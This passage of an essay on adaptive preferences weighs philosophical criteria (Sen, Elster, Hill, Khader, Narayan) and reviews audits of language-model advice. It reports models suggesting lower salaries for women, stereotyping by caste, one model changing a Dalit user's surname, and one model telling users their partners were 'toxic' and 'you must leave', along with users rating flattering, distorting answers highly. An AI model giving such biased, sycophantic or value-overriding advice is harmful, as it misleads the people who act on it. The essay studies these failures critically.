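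Even if a system measured her weight of 0.13 exactly, the measurement would not show whether the weight came from conviction or from deprivation. Attempts to "launder" preferences by removing the effects of bias or addiction would not settle that question either. Edelman and colleagues object, much as Nussbaum did to Harsanyi, that such corrections bring in outside judgements about what a good life requires.

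Tomašev and colleagues describe another proposal, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's view that someone whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of the values of their past, present and expected future selves. For the mother, this could give some weight to a later self who cares more about her health. But whether she ever becomes that person may depend on whether the app keeps offering her treatment, so the system would help determine the future values it was supposed to take into account.

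A system can also ask people what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that decisions alone may reveal too little about people's values, and that language models can learn from human writing much of what words such as "health" and "helpful" mean. If the mother tells an assistant that she would go to the clinic as long as her in-laws did not find out, it learns more from that statement than from years of her purchases. But if it has never occurred to her that her illness is worth treating, she will probably say that the tutoring matters more. An assistant that learned about mothers from other people's writing may treat that answer as normal.

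## Advice from language models on pay, family and caste

The mother's app learned from her own purchases, but a chatbot is trained on other people's writing before she uses it, so its advice may reflect what those people expect of mothers.

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. If wives in that text usually cook, nurse relatives and go without, the model will tend to write about wives the same way. The human ratings that developers use in later training can have a similar effect. A rater who believes that a good daughter looks after her parents may prefer answers that advise daughters to do so, and the training data will not record the reason for that preference.

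The choice of raters therefore matters. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) points out that developers have often relied on crowdworkers, technology workers and university students, and averaged their ratings into a single measure of what people prefer. Raters who compare two answers also can't separate what they personally like from what they think is good for the public. The paper examines a more varied survey, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries described in their own words how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of them requested. But even this survey recruited English-speaking crowdworkers, who are unlikely to include many women like those near Mahabubnagar.

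Training text and human ratings could push a model's advice in opposite directions. The model might learn from stories about Indian families that wives serve others, while raters in American cities might favour advice to put yourself first.

### Lower salaries and more parental leave

The clearest evidence comes from audits in which researchers ask a model the same question many times and change only who seems to be asking. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus what salary an applicant should request for junior and senior jobs in five fields in Denver. They included the applicant's sex, ethnicity or migrant status in the prompt, required a single dollar figure as the answer, and ran each version 30 times on each model.

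The suggested salaries differed significantly between groups in 111 of 400 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold. In some cases, models suggested substantially lower salaries for women than for men. But when the researchers asked models to mark users' answers to test questions, every significant difference between the sexes favoured women, even when the answers were wrong. A developer who checked only how models marked answers would have missed the lower salaries.

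*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* found the same pattern in more recent models. The study ran 80,000 queries on Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, giving equally qualified candidates typical men's or women's names. All four models recommended higher salaries for men. The gap averaged $5,820 and ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude.

The models also ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate for. The odds that parental leave would rank higher were 2.26 times as high for women as for men, and the odds for remote or hybrid work were 2.32 times as high. Stock options and relocation help ranked higher for men. The researchers asked 500 American adults which of the 25 items they associated with breadwinners and which with caregivers, and their answers closely matched the differences in the models' rankings.

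None of the prompts mentioned children or a wish for shorter hours. The models in effect assumed that a woman would trade money for time with her family, though she had not yet made any such choice. This stereotype in the models could cost a woman money if she followed their advice. The error in the mother's app is different because it involved misreading a record of sacrifice, and these models had no such record.

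The models may have learned, correctly, that women on average ask for flexible work more often than men. The researchers reply that an average is weak evidence about any particular woman, and that women's preferences partly reflect the care they expect to provide. They also cite earlier research in which the gap between men's and women's stated preferences shrank once people saw what family-friendly terms would cost them in long-term pay. Some women may therefore be asking for flexibility without knowing how much pay they would lose, and a model that recommends it without telling them does not help them.

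Models can produce cruder stereotypes outside the workplace. *Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025) examined to-do lists and other text that models generated about South Asian people in ten languages. The lists for Hindu women contained strongly domestic terms such as "housewife", whether or not the women were married. In descriptions of people's hobbies and values, the models associated divorced and widowed women with the household more than with family. The study did not examine responses to people asking for advice.

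Stereotyped advice harms people only if they act on it, and many people do act on what chatbots tell them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later said they had followed its advice, but it did not improve their well-being. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports an experiment in which few people adopted a model's moral advice when the model justified it badly. Advice to ask for parental leave is easy to justify, so a woman has little reason to be suspicious of it, and she can't see what the model would have told a man.

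### Marriage matches and caste names

Several audits have looked for caste stereotypes in models that people use in India. In *Sima AIunty*, Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026) took 200 anonymous profiles from Shaadi.com, an Indian matrimonial site, and made 5,000 versions by giving each profile every combination of five castes and five incomes. They asked five models to rate each version from the point of view of a 25-year-old of a stated caste who was "open to love but comes from a traditional family". The models gave separate scores out of ten for social acceptance, cultural compatibility and marital stability.

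The following differences are for GPT-5-nano when it took a man's point of view, after the researchers adjusted for other parts of the profile:

| | Social acceptance | Marital stability |
|---|---|---|
| Brahmin man: Dalit woman compared with Brahmin woman | −3.3 | −1.6 |
| Dalit man: Brahmin woman compared with Dalit woman | −3.8 | −2.4 |
| Any man: woman with lowest income compared with highest | −0.3 | −0.6 |

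Brahmins traditionally rank highest and Dalits lowest, yet the model gave matches between them lower scores whether the person seeking a partner was Brahmin or Dalit. More money barely raised those scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores differed even more by caste, while a small Qwen model's were fairly uniform. BharatGPT, which its developers adapted for Indian users, also rated Dalits lower.

These scores are not necessarily prejudiced. The prompt asked how a match would look to someone from a traditional family, and Naik and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in which only about 5% of Indian marriages crossed caste lines. A low score for social acceptance may accurately predict how the relatives would react. But if a matchmaking service averaged the three scores and called the result compatibility, it would misrepresent the family's disapproval as a fact about whether the couple suit each other. That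 would confuse a role penalty with welfare, much as the mother's app does, although here the model is predicting other people's reactions rather than interpreting anyone's choices.

Other audits asked models to fill in blanks in sentences. In 2025 MIT Technology Review reported widespread caste bias in OpenAI's products, including GPT-5. The Italian news site La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana reports that GPT-5 chose the stereotyped answer for about three-quarters of the 105 sentences in the investigation. It also reports that when Dhiraj Singha, a Dalit sociologist, asked ChatGPT to polish a fellowship application, ChatGPT changed his surname to Sharma, which is typical of privileged castes. Singha noticed the change, which was a small harm to a real user.

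The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) compared Grok, Gemini and Claude. When asked to name a person doing manual scavenging, the illegal but continuing practice of removing human waste by hand, Grok answered "Ramesh Valmiki". Valmiki is a surname associated with communities forced into this work. But when asked to polish professional biographies, Grok was more likely than the others to keep the word "Dalit", while Gemini removed it from descriptions of a researcher and a doctor. The audit gives individual answers rather than rates, so it doesn't show how often such answers occur.

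These stereotypes resemble the belief that a Hadi man is fit only to sweep latrines. A chatbot might reinforce that belief if he asked it what work to look for, but these audits did not test career advice to people of different castes.

Developers can reduce such associations. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) describes a method that intervenes while a model generates text, and reports lower caste bias in every model shown, from GPT-2 to the much newer GPT-OSS. However, *Lost in Translation* (2026), which tested stereotypes about caste, gender and other traits in several languages, warns that a lower bias score does not make a model fairer. A model could learn to avoid linking Dalits with sewage work in a fill-in-the-blank test and still advise a Dalit applicant to aim low.

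### Advice to carers and unhappy partners

A chatbot can also fail people who put others first by treating their choice as a problem to fix. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI systems that support family carers, criticises models for telling people in close-knit families "you need to set boundaries", and for suggesting that they hire help without asking whether they can afford it. It also cites earlier research in which models gave users who seemed to be patients or carers 17% more supportive language but 19% less specific information than they gave professionals. A daughter who has decided to look after her father at home may therefore get sympathy when she needs instructions for lifting him safely.

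*RubRIX* (2026), a checklist for judging advice to carers, covers both answers that accept a carer's exhaustion as her duty and answers that tell her that her duty doesn't matter. For the first, it checks whether an answer misses signs that she is playing down her own needs or uses phrases such as "as a wife/daughter you should". For the second, it checks whether the answer ignores the way her culture provides care.

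Abusive relationships make it harder to say what a good answer is. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) took models' answers about partners who use technology to abuse people and checked them against guidance from organisations such as the American National Domestic Violence Hotline. Such checks can catch dangerous or false advice. But a woman in Vasanti's position, who hates the violence and stays because she expects to end up on the street if she leaves, needs the model to ask why she is staying.

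*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Claude's maker, Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million real conversations from one week in December 2025. It used Claude Opus 4.5 to look for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's values or lead to actions that did not fit those values. In a validation test, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

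Severe cases were rare, with severe potential to distort value judgements in about one conversation in 2,100. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems. In one group of severe cases, Claude repeatedly called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users "you must leave" or "you deserve better", without helping them work out what they themselves valued. Some users ended relationships based on these judgements.

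This is the best available evidence that a model can push people toward self-interest when they might have chosen otherwise. It does not show how often that happened, because some of the partners may have been dangerous and the researchers had only the user's account. Most users had asked Claude for a verdict, so it was not usually imposing its view on reluctant people.

### Ratings before and after people act

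Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that Anthropic's users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They found that conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had written and then regretting it. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly.

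The people who click these buttons may not be typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Still, the result suggests a weakness in using ratings as evidence of welfare, even among people who are not deprived. Someone who rates advice before acting on it is rating how it feels to receive it. An exhausted daughter may well give a thumbs up to a chatbot that calls her wonderful, whether or not her health is failing.

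Training on ratings doesn't necessarily make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out problem answers. They then selected answers with a preference model, which predicts what people will prefer and which developers use in training. Users seem to like problem answers, but stronger selection didn't raise their rate much. It didn't lower the rate much either, so the preference model didn't correct the problem.

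Anthropic reports that newer models are less sycophantic, meaning less prone to flatter users or agree with them too readily. This should make them more likely to disagree with a woman who tells them her own illness is not worth treating. But the share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers cannot tell whether it rose because of changes in the models, the users or the people who chose to leave ratings.

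Their definition of the problem would also miss adaptive preferences. They count a person as empowered in a situation if her beliefs are accurate and her judgements and actions fit her own values, even if her options are poor. Suppose a wife sincerely believes she should eat last, and a chatbot helps her plan the family's meals on that basis. She meets the definition as long as she has the facts right, however little food is left for her.

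### How to test for the error itself

None of these studies tests whether a model treats a person's sacrifice as evidence that the sacrifice is good for her. To test this, researchers would need to give the model a record of her choices and independent evidence about her welfare.

Researchers could show a language model a year of a woman's spending and a doctor's letter explaining how much a monthly treatment would help her. In one version, she usually goes without the treatment to pay for her son's tutoring. In the other, she goes without it equally often to pay for an evening class that only she enjoys. The model would predict her next choice and then rate, from 0 to 10, how much the treatment would improve her own life.

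Suppose the model rates the treatment at 8 when it is given only the doctor's letter, and at 6 when it is also told that she keeps choosing the class. The lower rating may be reasonable, because she knows how her illness feels and still prefers something else for herself. Her payments for her son's tutoring are weaker evidence of her own good, so they should lower the rating by less. If the rating also falls to 6 in the tutoring version, the model is treating a choice she makes for her son as one she makes for herself.

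Changing the mother to a father would show whether the model makes the mistake more readily about women. Adding a sentence about in-laws who would blame her should make the model rely even less on her choices. Researchers could run the test on the same model before and after its training on human ratings to see whether the ratings contribute to the mistake. The salary audits could not separate the effects of the training text from those of the ratings. To cover more illnesses, researchers could adapt the 102 medical questions in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), which measured whether a model's advice to seek medical help changed with signs of the user's identity.

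Testing for the opposite failure requires a separate version, in which the woman writes that she has discussed the treatment with her doctor, can afford it and has decided to wait until her son's exams are over. She asks only for help choosing a tutor. The researchers would count how often the model urges her to put herself first instead of answering the question. They would also need to follow real users for several months, because a thumbs up at the end of a conversation would not show how they felt months later.

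## How to tell a commitment from a choice shaped by deprivation

A mother may put her son's tutoring ahead of her own treatment out of conviction, or because she has never thought her illness worth treating. Philosophers have proposed several criteria for distinguishing these reasons, but each works well for only some of the cases from India and Zambia.

### The cases side by side

The entries for aims and beliefs in this table are the likeliest reading of the evidence, and several are little better than guesses.

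| Who | What observers saw | Likely aim | Beliefs | Real options | Whether the choice changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widows at Singur | Rarely reported ill health | Unknown | Perhaps that poor health was normal | Probably little food or medical care | Nobody tested this |
| Wives who eat last | Ate after the men, and sometimes ate less | Respect, care for the family or avoiding trouble | Some thought it proper, others felt they had no choice | Often poor prospects outside the marriage | Women with more say at home ate last less often |
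| Sisters in northern India | Signed land over to their brothers | Keeping a brother's help and a good name | Many knew their rights, and some thought signing was fair | The land or a brother's protection | More women inherited where a woman headed the village council |
| Vasanti | Stayed for years with a violent husband | Keeping a home | The beatings were bad but part of a woman's lot | The marriage or, as far as she knew, the street | She left and went back to her family |
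| Jayamma | Carried bricks for 45 years | Supporting her family | Either that this was normal or that it was a bad deal with no way out | No better job for women at the kiln | Nobody offered her a better job |
| Women near Mahabubnagar | Did not ask for clean water | No sacrifice involved | They were not malnourished | No reliable clean water | They demanded it after a government programme |
| Wives in Lusaka | Did not use a voucher for contraception | Avoiding a husband's anger, or obeying his refusal | They did not want a baby soon | An appointment only if he signed | More went when they could go alone |
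| Wives in Madhya Pradesh | Did little paid work | Sparing a husband's reputation, or not working for money he would control | Some disapproved of working wives | Wages paid into his account | More worked when they received their own wages |
| Labourers in Odisha | Refused another caste's work | Keeping a caste rule or avoiding shame | The work belonged to other people | A real job at good pay | Secrecy made no measurable difference |

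Privacy was enough to change what some wives in Lusaka chose, while the women near Mahabubnagar needed information and Vasanti needed somewhere to go. Many of the men in Odisha still refused even when their choice was secret. No single cause, such as low self-esteem, explains all these cases.

Part of the confusion comes from calling all these things preferences. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) proposes distinguishing beliefs, choices, desires and values instead. The village women had a false belief about their health. Some wives in Lusaka made a choice that would have been different without their husbands present. If Nussbaum is right about Jayamma, she lacked a desire for a better job. Some of the men in Odisha seem to have held a value. Information can correct a false belief, and a private appointment can change a choice, but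 neither would do much to change a value.

The same paper warns that people hold some values sacred and consider it a violation even to weigh them against something else. This might explain why so many men in Odisha refused at every price. It would also make the men hard to question, because someone who thinks a rule is beyond discussion may take offence at being asked about it.

Only the last three rows come from randomised experiments. Nobody changed the widows' or Jayamma's circumstances to see what they would do, so there is very little evidence to apply the criteria to.

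### Fasting and starving

Sen compared a person who fasts with a person who starves. Both go without food and may be equally undernourished, but only the person who is fasting could choose to eat. Sen took this as a reason to look at people's capabilities as well as their actual condition, because people in the same condition can have very different opportunities.

On the festival of Karva Chauth, many married Hindu women in northern India fast from sunrise until the moon appears, in the hope that their husbands will live long. A wife who does this with plenty of food at home is fasting in Sen's sense, but a wife who eats nothing that day because her husband and children finished the rice is not. A record of who ate what would look the same for both women.

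Even with a full kitchen, the wife may not have a real opportunity to eat if her mother-in-law would never forgive her for eating. When assessing her options, an observer has to include the penalty for going against what is expected of a wife.

Fasting can harm the body even when the person is free to eat. Gandhi's 21-day fast in 1943, while the British held him prisoner, could have killed him. It was excellent evidence of what he cared about, but very poor evidence that fasting was good for him. Sen's comparison of fasting with starving helps an observer work out whether someone had a choice, but not why a person who could eat declines to.

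### A wife who is glad to serve

The philosopher Thomas Hill invented a harder case in *Servility and self-respect* (1973). His deferential wife wears the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his career. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She loves him, but her deference is more than an expression of love, and she isn't trading it for his deference in other matters. She is happy and proud to serve him. Hill was puzzled because something seems wrong here, yet other people seem to have no right to complain if she sacrifices only her own interests.

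In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Garnett makes the case harder still by removing every outside pressure. The wife does not fear violence or a ruinous divorce, and she isn't making the best of poor options. Garnett admits this is unrealistic, because most women who accept unequal relationships probably do so for lack of anything better. He compares them to someone who hands her purse to a mugger, whose problem is the mugger and not her attitude to purses.

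The changes that led the wives in Lusaka and Madhya Pradesh to choose differently would not affect the deferential wife. She would make the same choices even if she could choose in secret, had her own bank account and had a comfortable flat to move to. If something is wrong, it must be in her values or in how she came to have them.

### Freedom to do otherwise

Nussbaum quotes a practical test that Elster proposed for ruling out adaptive preferences. If I want to do something and am free either to do it or not to do it, then "my want cannot be shaped by necessity". The test correctly rules out adaptation when someone fasts but is free to eat. It also gives an observer in Lusaka reason to be suspicious when a wife turns down an appointment that she could attend only with her husband's signature.

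Elster's test doesn't account for the fact that people often form their preferences long before they are free to choose otherwise. Suppose engineers install a clean tap near Mahabubnagar, and a woman goes on drawing water from the old pond as she has done for forty years. By Elster's test, her preference for the pond isn't adaptive because she is now free to use the tap, even though she formed that preference when there was no tap.

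Elster's test also requires deciding how bad the consequences of an alternative can be before a person no longer counts as free to choose it. A sister in Rajasthan is legally free to keep her share of the land, but she may lose her relationship with her brother if she does. Some people would call that a free choice with serious consequences, and others would say she has no real choice.

Someone who fails the test may still have a preference that was not shaped by necessity. A nun in a convent with a locked gate is not free to leave, but she might stay even if the gate were unlocked. Elster infers only that a person who is free to choose otherwise has not adapted her preference to necessity.

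The deferential wife passes Elster's test, since she could live differently. Elster could still object to her preference if someone else deliberately induced it, which he treats as a separate problem. Mill thought wives in general became submissive this way. In *The Subjection of Women* he argued that men wanted affection as well as obedience, and had used the whole of girls' education to get it. If Mill was right, her present freedom is little evidence of whether her wish to serve is her own. But an observer would then need to know how she grew up, and Elster's test was meant to avoid such inquiries.

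### Approving of one's own motives

Another common criterion is reflective endorsement. A motive counts as someone's own if she approves of it when she thinks about it. A smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes acts on a desire he rejects, whereas someone who gets up at five to pray usually acts on a desire she is glad to have.

An observer who uses this criterion has to ask whether the person approves of her motive, rather than whether she approves of her choice. Vasanti might well have said she approved of her decision to stay, since she expected to end up on the street if she left. But if asked whether she was glad to be acting out of fear, she would surely have said no, and only that answer distinguishes her from a woman who stays out of devotion.

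The deferential wife can meet the criterion of reflective endorsement, because she can think about her role for as long as she likes and still be proud of it. Garnett argues that no modern version of the criterion could reliably exclude her. People can build their characters around almost anything, and she may have learned deference the way other people learn honesty. He calls this the problem of the plastic self. Some philosophers accept the result and say she is perfectly autonomous.

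The case of the women near Mahabubnagar shows a different weakness in relying on people's approval of their own motives. The women could have approved wholeheartedly of how they fed their families and still been wrong about whether the food was adequate.

### Equal worth and oppressive norms

Hill's own answer was that the deferential wife lacks self-respect. In a later essay, *Self-respect reconsidered*, he explains that people can lack it by failing to appreciate their equal basic rights as human beings. They may not know they have equal status, or may know it but value it too little.

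On this view, the test is her reason for giving things up, not how much she gives up. Another wife might make the same move to a new city for her husband's job because she loves him and he moved for hers five years ago, and a record of the two moves would not show the difference.

Hill's criterion identifies servility well, but servility is a poor guide to whether someone's judgements about her welfare are reliable. Vasanti did not see herself as a person with rights that her husband was violating, so she counts as servile by Hill's criterion, yet she was right that the beatings were bad for her. The village women might have had self-respect and still wrongly believed that they were eating enough.

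The philosopher Natalie Stoljar proposed a criterion based on norms instead of self-worth. Khader, in *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, explains that for Stoljar, women do not act autonomously when they are guided by oppressive norms they have absorbed, such as the idea that having children matters more for women than education. A woman can pass Hill's test but fail Stoljar's if she is certain that she is her brother's equal and still believes that looking after elderly parents is a daughter's job.

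Stoljar's criterion casts doubt on the choices of the deferential wife and of the many sisters who think it wrong to claim their parents' land. But a sister who also needs her brother's protection might sign away her claim even if she didn't think it wrong to keep it. Khader points out that, in practice, it is very hard to distinguish people who have absorbed a norm from people who merely comply with it, especially for an observer from another culture who expects people to follow tradition without thinking.

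She also asks why a girl should lose her autonomy by absorbing a norm when a boy does not. A boy who learns that men should earn money has had the same kind of upbringing as a girl who learns that women should not. Stoljar could reply that the girl's norm works against her. That is a good reason to criticise the norm, but it does not show that her decisions are not her own.

Garnett raises a similar objection. Someone who accepts a false value has made a mistake, but people often make mistakes while governing themselves. He suggests looking instead at how the wife treats her husband's wishes. She gives them great weight *whatever they happen to be*, which puts him in charge of her life. Garnett compares such a life to a ghost-written book. Her decision to live this way may be fully autonomous, but the life she has chosen contains less autonomy than other lives.

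His account suggests a way to tell deference from love. If a husband wants to take a job that will ruin his health, a wife who cares about his good will probably argue with him, while a deferential wife is more likely to go along with him. Similarly, one could ask whether a mother would keep paying for tutoring if it stopped helping her son but her husband still wanted it. Someone who has only seen the family's wishes and interests coincide cannot answer that question.

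### Harm and better conditions

Some philosophers start with a choice's effect on the person who makes it. Jean Hampton held that a preference is not truly a person's own if it conflicts with her basic human needs. Di Tullio's *Entre la libertad de elección y las preferencias adaptativas* (2021) retells Hampton's main example, a housewife called Terry. Terry had two unruly sons and a husband who worked long hours at a law firm. While pregnant with twins, she did nearly all the housework, and by the end of the third month she looked almost like a corpse. One twin died in the womb, and the other was born three months early with many medical problems. When Hampton criticised the husband, a friend replied that women like her and Terry accepted this division of work and that he had done nothing wrong.

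Hampton concluded that Terry's acceptance was not authentic, and she would have said the same if Terry had arranged things better only to avoid disapproval. Di Tullio objects that hardly anyone could meet this standard, since everybody responds to other people's expectations, and asks who is free enough of them to judge. Hampton's rule about basic needs would also count against Gandhi, who fasted for a purpose he had thought about for years.

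Khader therefore combines harm with two further conditions. In the version that LibreTexts quotes, a preference is adaptive if:

1. it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing;
2. she formed it under conditions that were bad for her basic flourishing;
3. we do not think she would have formed it under good conditions.

The women near Mahabubnagar meet all three conditions. A nun who turned down a university place probably does not meet the second, so she avoids the insult that Terlazzo found in Nussbaum's approach. The case of the deferential wife is less clear. If she is healthy, educated and well fed, she may not meet even the first condition, unless basic flourishing includes having some projects of one's own. Khader's idea of flourishing does not settle this, because she deliberately keeps it vague and minimal so that people from different cultures can agree on it.

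In another version from the same book, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the third condition is instead that people *might be persuaded to change* the preference after examining it and experiencing better conditions. The two versions give different results for a seventy-year-old widow who would have expected proper medical care if she had grown up with it, but whom nobody can now persuade to see a doctor. Her preference is adaptive under the version about how she formed it, but not under the version about whether she might change it.

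It can also be hard to say when conditions have become good enough. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses women who received small loans meant to empower them and still preferred a subordinate role. It argues that neither Nussbaum nor Baber can explain this preference satisfactorily, and looks for an explanation in people's need for recognition from others. If neighbours respect only obedient wives, a woman with a loan may earn more, but she must still obey her husband to be respected. Khader could therefore say that conditions had not really improved. But if defenders of the test can always say this when a preference persists, no evidence could count against the test.

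### Distorted values and forced trade-offs

Khader distinguishes people whose values have been distorted by deprivation from people who face a forced trade-off. A woman with distorted values does not think some basic good is worth having, either at all or for someone like her. In a forced trade-off, a woman values everything she should but can protect one good only by giving up another.

Her example of a trade-off is a wife who has unprotected sex with her husband despite the risk of HIV. The wife may know the danger and want to avoid it, but she accepts the risk because she could lose his income and her physical safety if she refused. A leaflet about HIV or a talk about self-esteem would not address those reasons.

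*Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* describes a mother who marries off her ten-year-old daughter. She knows that child marriage is harmful, but she cannot feed the girl and expects her to die otherwise. The paper says that most writers follow Khader in treating such trade-offs as a type of adaptive preference, but argues that they are not adaptive preferences. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews similarly complains that there is nothing wrong with these people's preferences, only with their choices. Distinguishing such trade-offs from adaptive preferences seems better, because calling the mother's preference adaptive suggests that she needs to change her mind rather than get food.

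One way to tell the difference is to ask what would happen if conditions improved and then got worse again. If Vasanti had lost her home and income and had nowhere to go but back to her husband, she might have gone, but she would have hated it as much as before. Her ranking of the options would have stayed the same. If the clean water near Mahabubnagar ran out, the women might have to drink dirty water again, but they would no longer think it was harmless.

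The same question helps with Gandhi's fast of 1943, which is a problem for Khader's definition if we take it literally. The fast seems to meet all three conditions: it threatened his health, he chose it in captivity, and he would not have chosen it in a free country. But a free country would have removed his reason to fast without changing how he ranked his health against his cause. His case shows that a person can face a terrible trade-off and still choose out of commitment.

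Deprivation may also distort only some of a person's values. Khader argues that people with adaptive preferences usually fail to want what is good for them in some areas but not others. Jayamma fits this description, since she accepted low pay at the kiln but refused to work as a servant. It therefore makes more sense to assess each preference separately than to ask whether a person has adapted.

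### Knowing bargains and dismissed testimony

In *Minds of Their Own*, Uma Narayan (2002) objected to the assumption that women who follow restrictive customs must be either dupes who believe whatever they are told or prisoners forced to obey. She discussed women of the Sufi Pirzada community in Delhi, who lived in seclusion and veiled themselves outside. They disliked the limits on their movement and education but valued the modesty and standing that came with veiling. They could not accept the parts of the custom they liked and reject the rest.

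Most of the criteria work poorly for women who veil as part of a bargain. They could not stop veiling without unacceptable consequences, so Elster's test cannot rule out that their preference is adaptive. Under Stoljar's criterion, their wish for modesty might count as the product of an oppressive norm. If an interviewer asked only whether they approved of veiling, a yes or no would not reveal the bargain. The interviewer would learn more by asking about each part of it separately, for example whether a woman would keep the veil if she could also go to college.

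Khader draws on Narayan to defend a teenage girl who accepts the husband her parents propose. The girl may dream of a career, but there are no decent jobs for girls who finish school, and marriage offers some security. Stopping the wedding without offering her another way to live could leave her worse off. If outsiders decide she lacks autonomy, they have little reason to ask why she is leaving school, and may never find out that the real problem is violence in the classroom.

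In *Adaptive Preferences*, a handbook chapter, Khader adds that defining adaptive preferences as failures of autonomy encourages people to discount what the deprived say about their own lives. The Notre Dame reviewer replies that this is a moral or practical reason to avoid the label and cannot show that the label is false. The reply is logically fair, but observers who often misread people's motives should still be slow to apply a label that lets them discount what those people say.

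Non-philosophers feel this temptation too. *Adaptive Preferences: An Empirical Investigation of Feminist Perspectives* found that ordinary people often attributed adaptive attitudes to a woman who endures domestic violence. Vasanti's story shows that this guess could easily be wrong.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes raised a related objection about disability in *The Minority Body* (2016). Many disabled people say that they live well and would not want to be otherwise. Non-disabled people often attribute this to adaptation, as Sen did with the widows at Singur. Barnes accepts that a disability can bring particular losses, but denies that being disabled by itself makes a life worse overall. Disabled people's testimony is some of the best evidence on that question. Anyone who dismisses it as adaptive has already assumed that disability is bad, which is the point in dispute.

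Her objection is strong when the supposed harm is in dispute. It is much weaker against a claim about hunger, because a woman's weight and blood count are evidence whatever anyone thinks of her way of life. Sen's reading of the widows falls somewhere in between, because everyone agrees that illness is bad but nobody examined the widows to find out how ill they were.

People who have lived through deprivation also use the idea themselves. Nussbaum quotes Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister, who wrote in a British prison that Indians had come to think like good servants in an English country house, hoping for promotion to the upper rooms. He was describing his own people, and he meant the description as a step towards independence. His example shows that the diagnosis need not be an insult, though it doesn't justify outsiders saying the same about people they have barely met.

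### When the criteria disagree

Many of the disagreements arise because the criteria answer different questions. The deferential wife approves of her motives even though she undervalues her own interests, and she may lack nothing basic. An observer can conclude that she means what she says and that her deference doesn't prove that moving house was good for her, but it would be rash to conclude that she is deprived.

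Someone who only wants to know how well a person is living doesn't need to settle much of the dispute about motives first. Whether a woman fasts out of devotion or goes hungry out of resignation, her choice is not evidence that she has eaten enough. A medical check would be more useful for finding that out than any theory of autonomy.

Motives matter more when an observer has to decide whether to respect or question a choice. In that case, the most useful evidence is what people do after they have had better options, privacy and accurate information for some time. Even this evidence has limits, as an example with invented numbers illustrates.

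Suppose that 100 women put their families' health ahead of their own, 50 from conviction and 50 because they have never known anything else. All of them then get two years of free, private treatment nearby, though going still takes time away from their families. If 90% of the women with convictions and 40% of the others still put their families first, then 65 women (45 + 20) do not change, of whom 45, or 69%, act from conviction. Of the 35 who do change, only 5, or 14%, had acted from conviction.

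A woman who stops putting herself last therefore reveals more than a woman who doesn't. If the treatment continued for ten years and only 10% of the women without convictions still put themselves last, conviction would explain 45 of the 50 remaining cases, or 90%. But an observer can rarely wait ten years, and a sick woman may not live that long.

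## Responses that leave commitments in place

When a wife offers her husband a kidney, the transplant team has to decide within months whether to accept it. She may be acting from love, from fear of his family, or because refusing has never occurred to her. Transplant teams have developed ways to check such offers without forbidding them, and designers of preference learners could use some of these methods.

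### Who gives kidneys and who receives them

In India, most kidneys for transplant come from living relatives. *Gender gap persists in India's organ transplants* (Bajeli-Datt, 2026) reports government figures showing that living donors gave 12,491 kidneys in 2025. Women were 71% of the donors and 23% of the recipients. The gap is smaller in the United States, where women were about 64% of living kidney donors and 36% of recipients in 2022, according to *Access to treatment in chronic kidney disease, dialysis and transplantation*.

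Some of this gap may have causes other than pressure. In many countries men develop kidney failure more often than women, so wives have more occasions to give. A poor family may also want to spare its main earner an operation. But *Gender and kidney transplantation* describes an unpublished survey of 267 Indian kidney specialists in which 64% blamed families' unwillingness to donate to a woman, and 44% said that women were reluctant to take a relative's kidney. About 70% of donors to men were spouses, while 85% of donors to women were parents. These are doctors' impressions, not records of what families said, but they suggest that husbands seldom give kidneys to their wives.

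Donating a kidney raises the donor's risk of kidney failure even when the operation goes well, though the risk remains low. *Sex and Gender Differences in Kidney Transplantation* reports that in the United States about 15 of every 10,000 white women who donate develop kidney failure within 15 years, as do about 59 of every 10,000 Black women. Donors report a quality of life as good as or better than other people's, perhaps partly because they stay in closer touch with doctors. The comparison also favors donors because transplant teams turn away people in poor health.

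ThePrint's *Give priority to women, close kin of deceased donors for organ transplant* (2025) reports that in August 2025 India's national transplant organisation advised the states to give women extra points on the waiting list for organs from deceased donors. This helps women who do not want to take a kidney from a relative, and it does not override any donor's choice. But deceased donors supplied only 1,986 kidneys in 2025. Even if all of them had gone to women, women would have received only 4,821 of the year's 14,477 kidneys, or one in three. The advice also does not address how families decide who should donate.

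### Interviewing the donor alone

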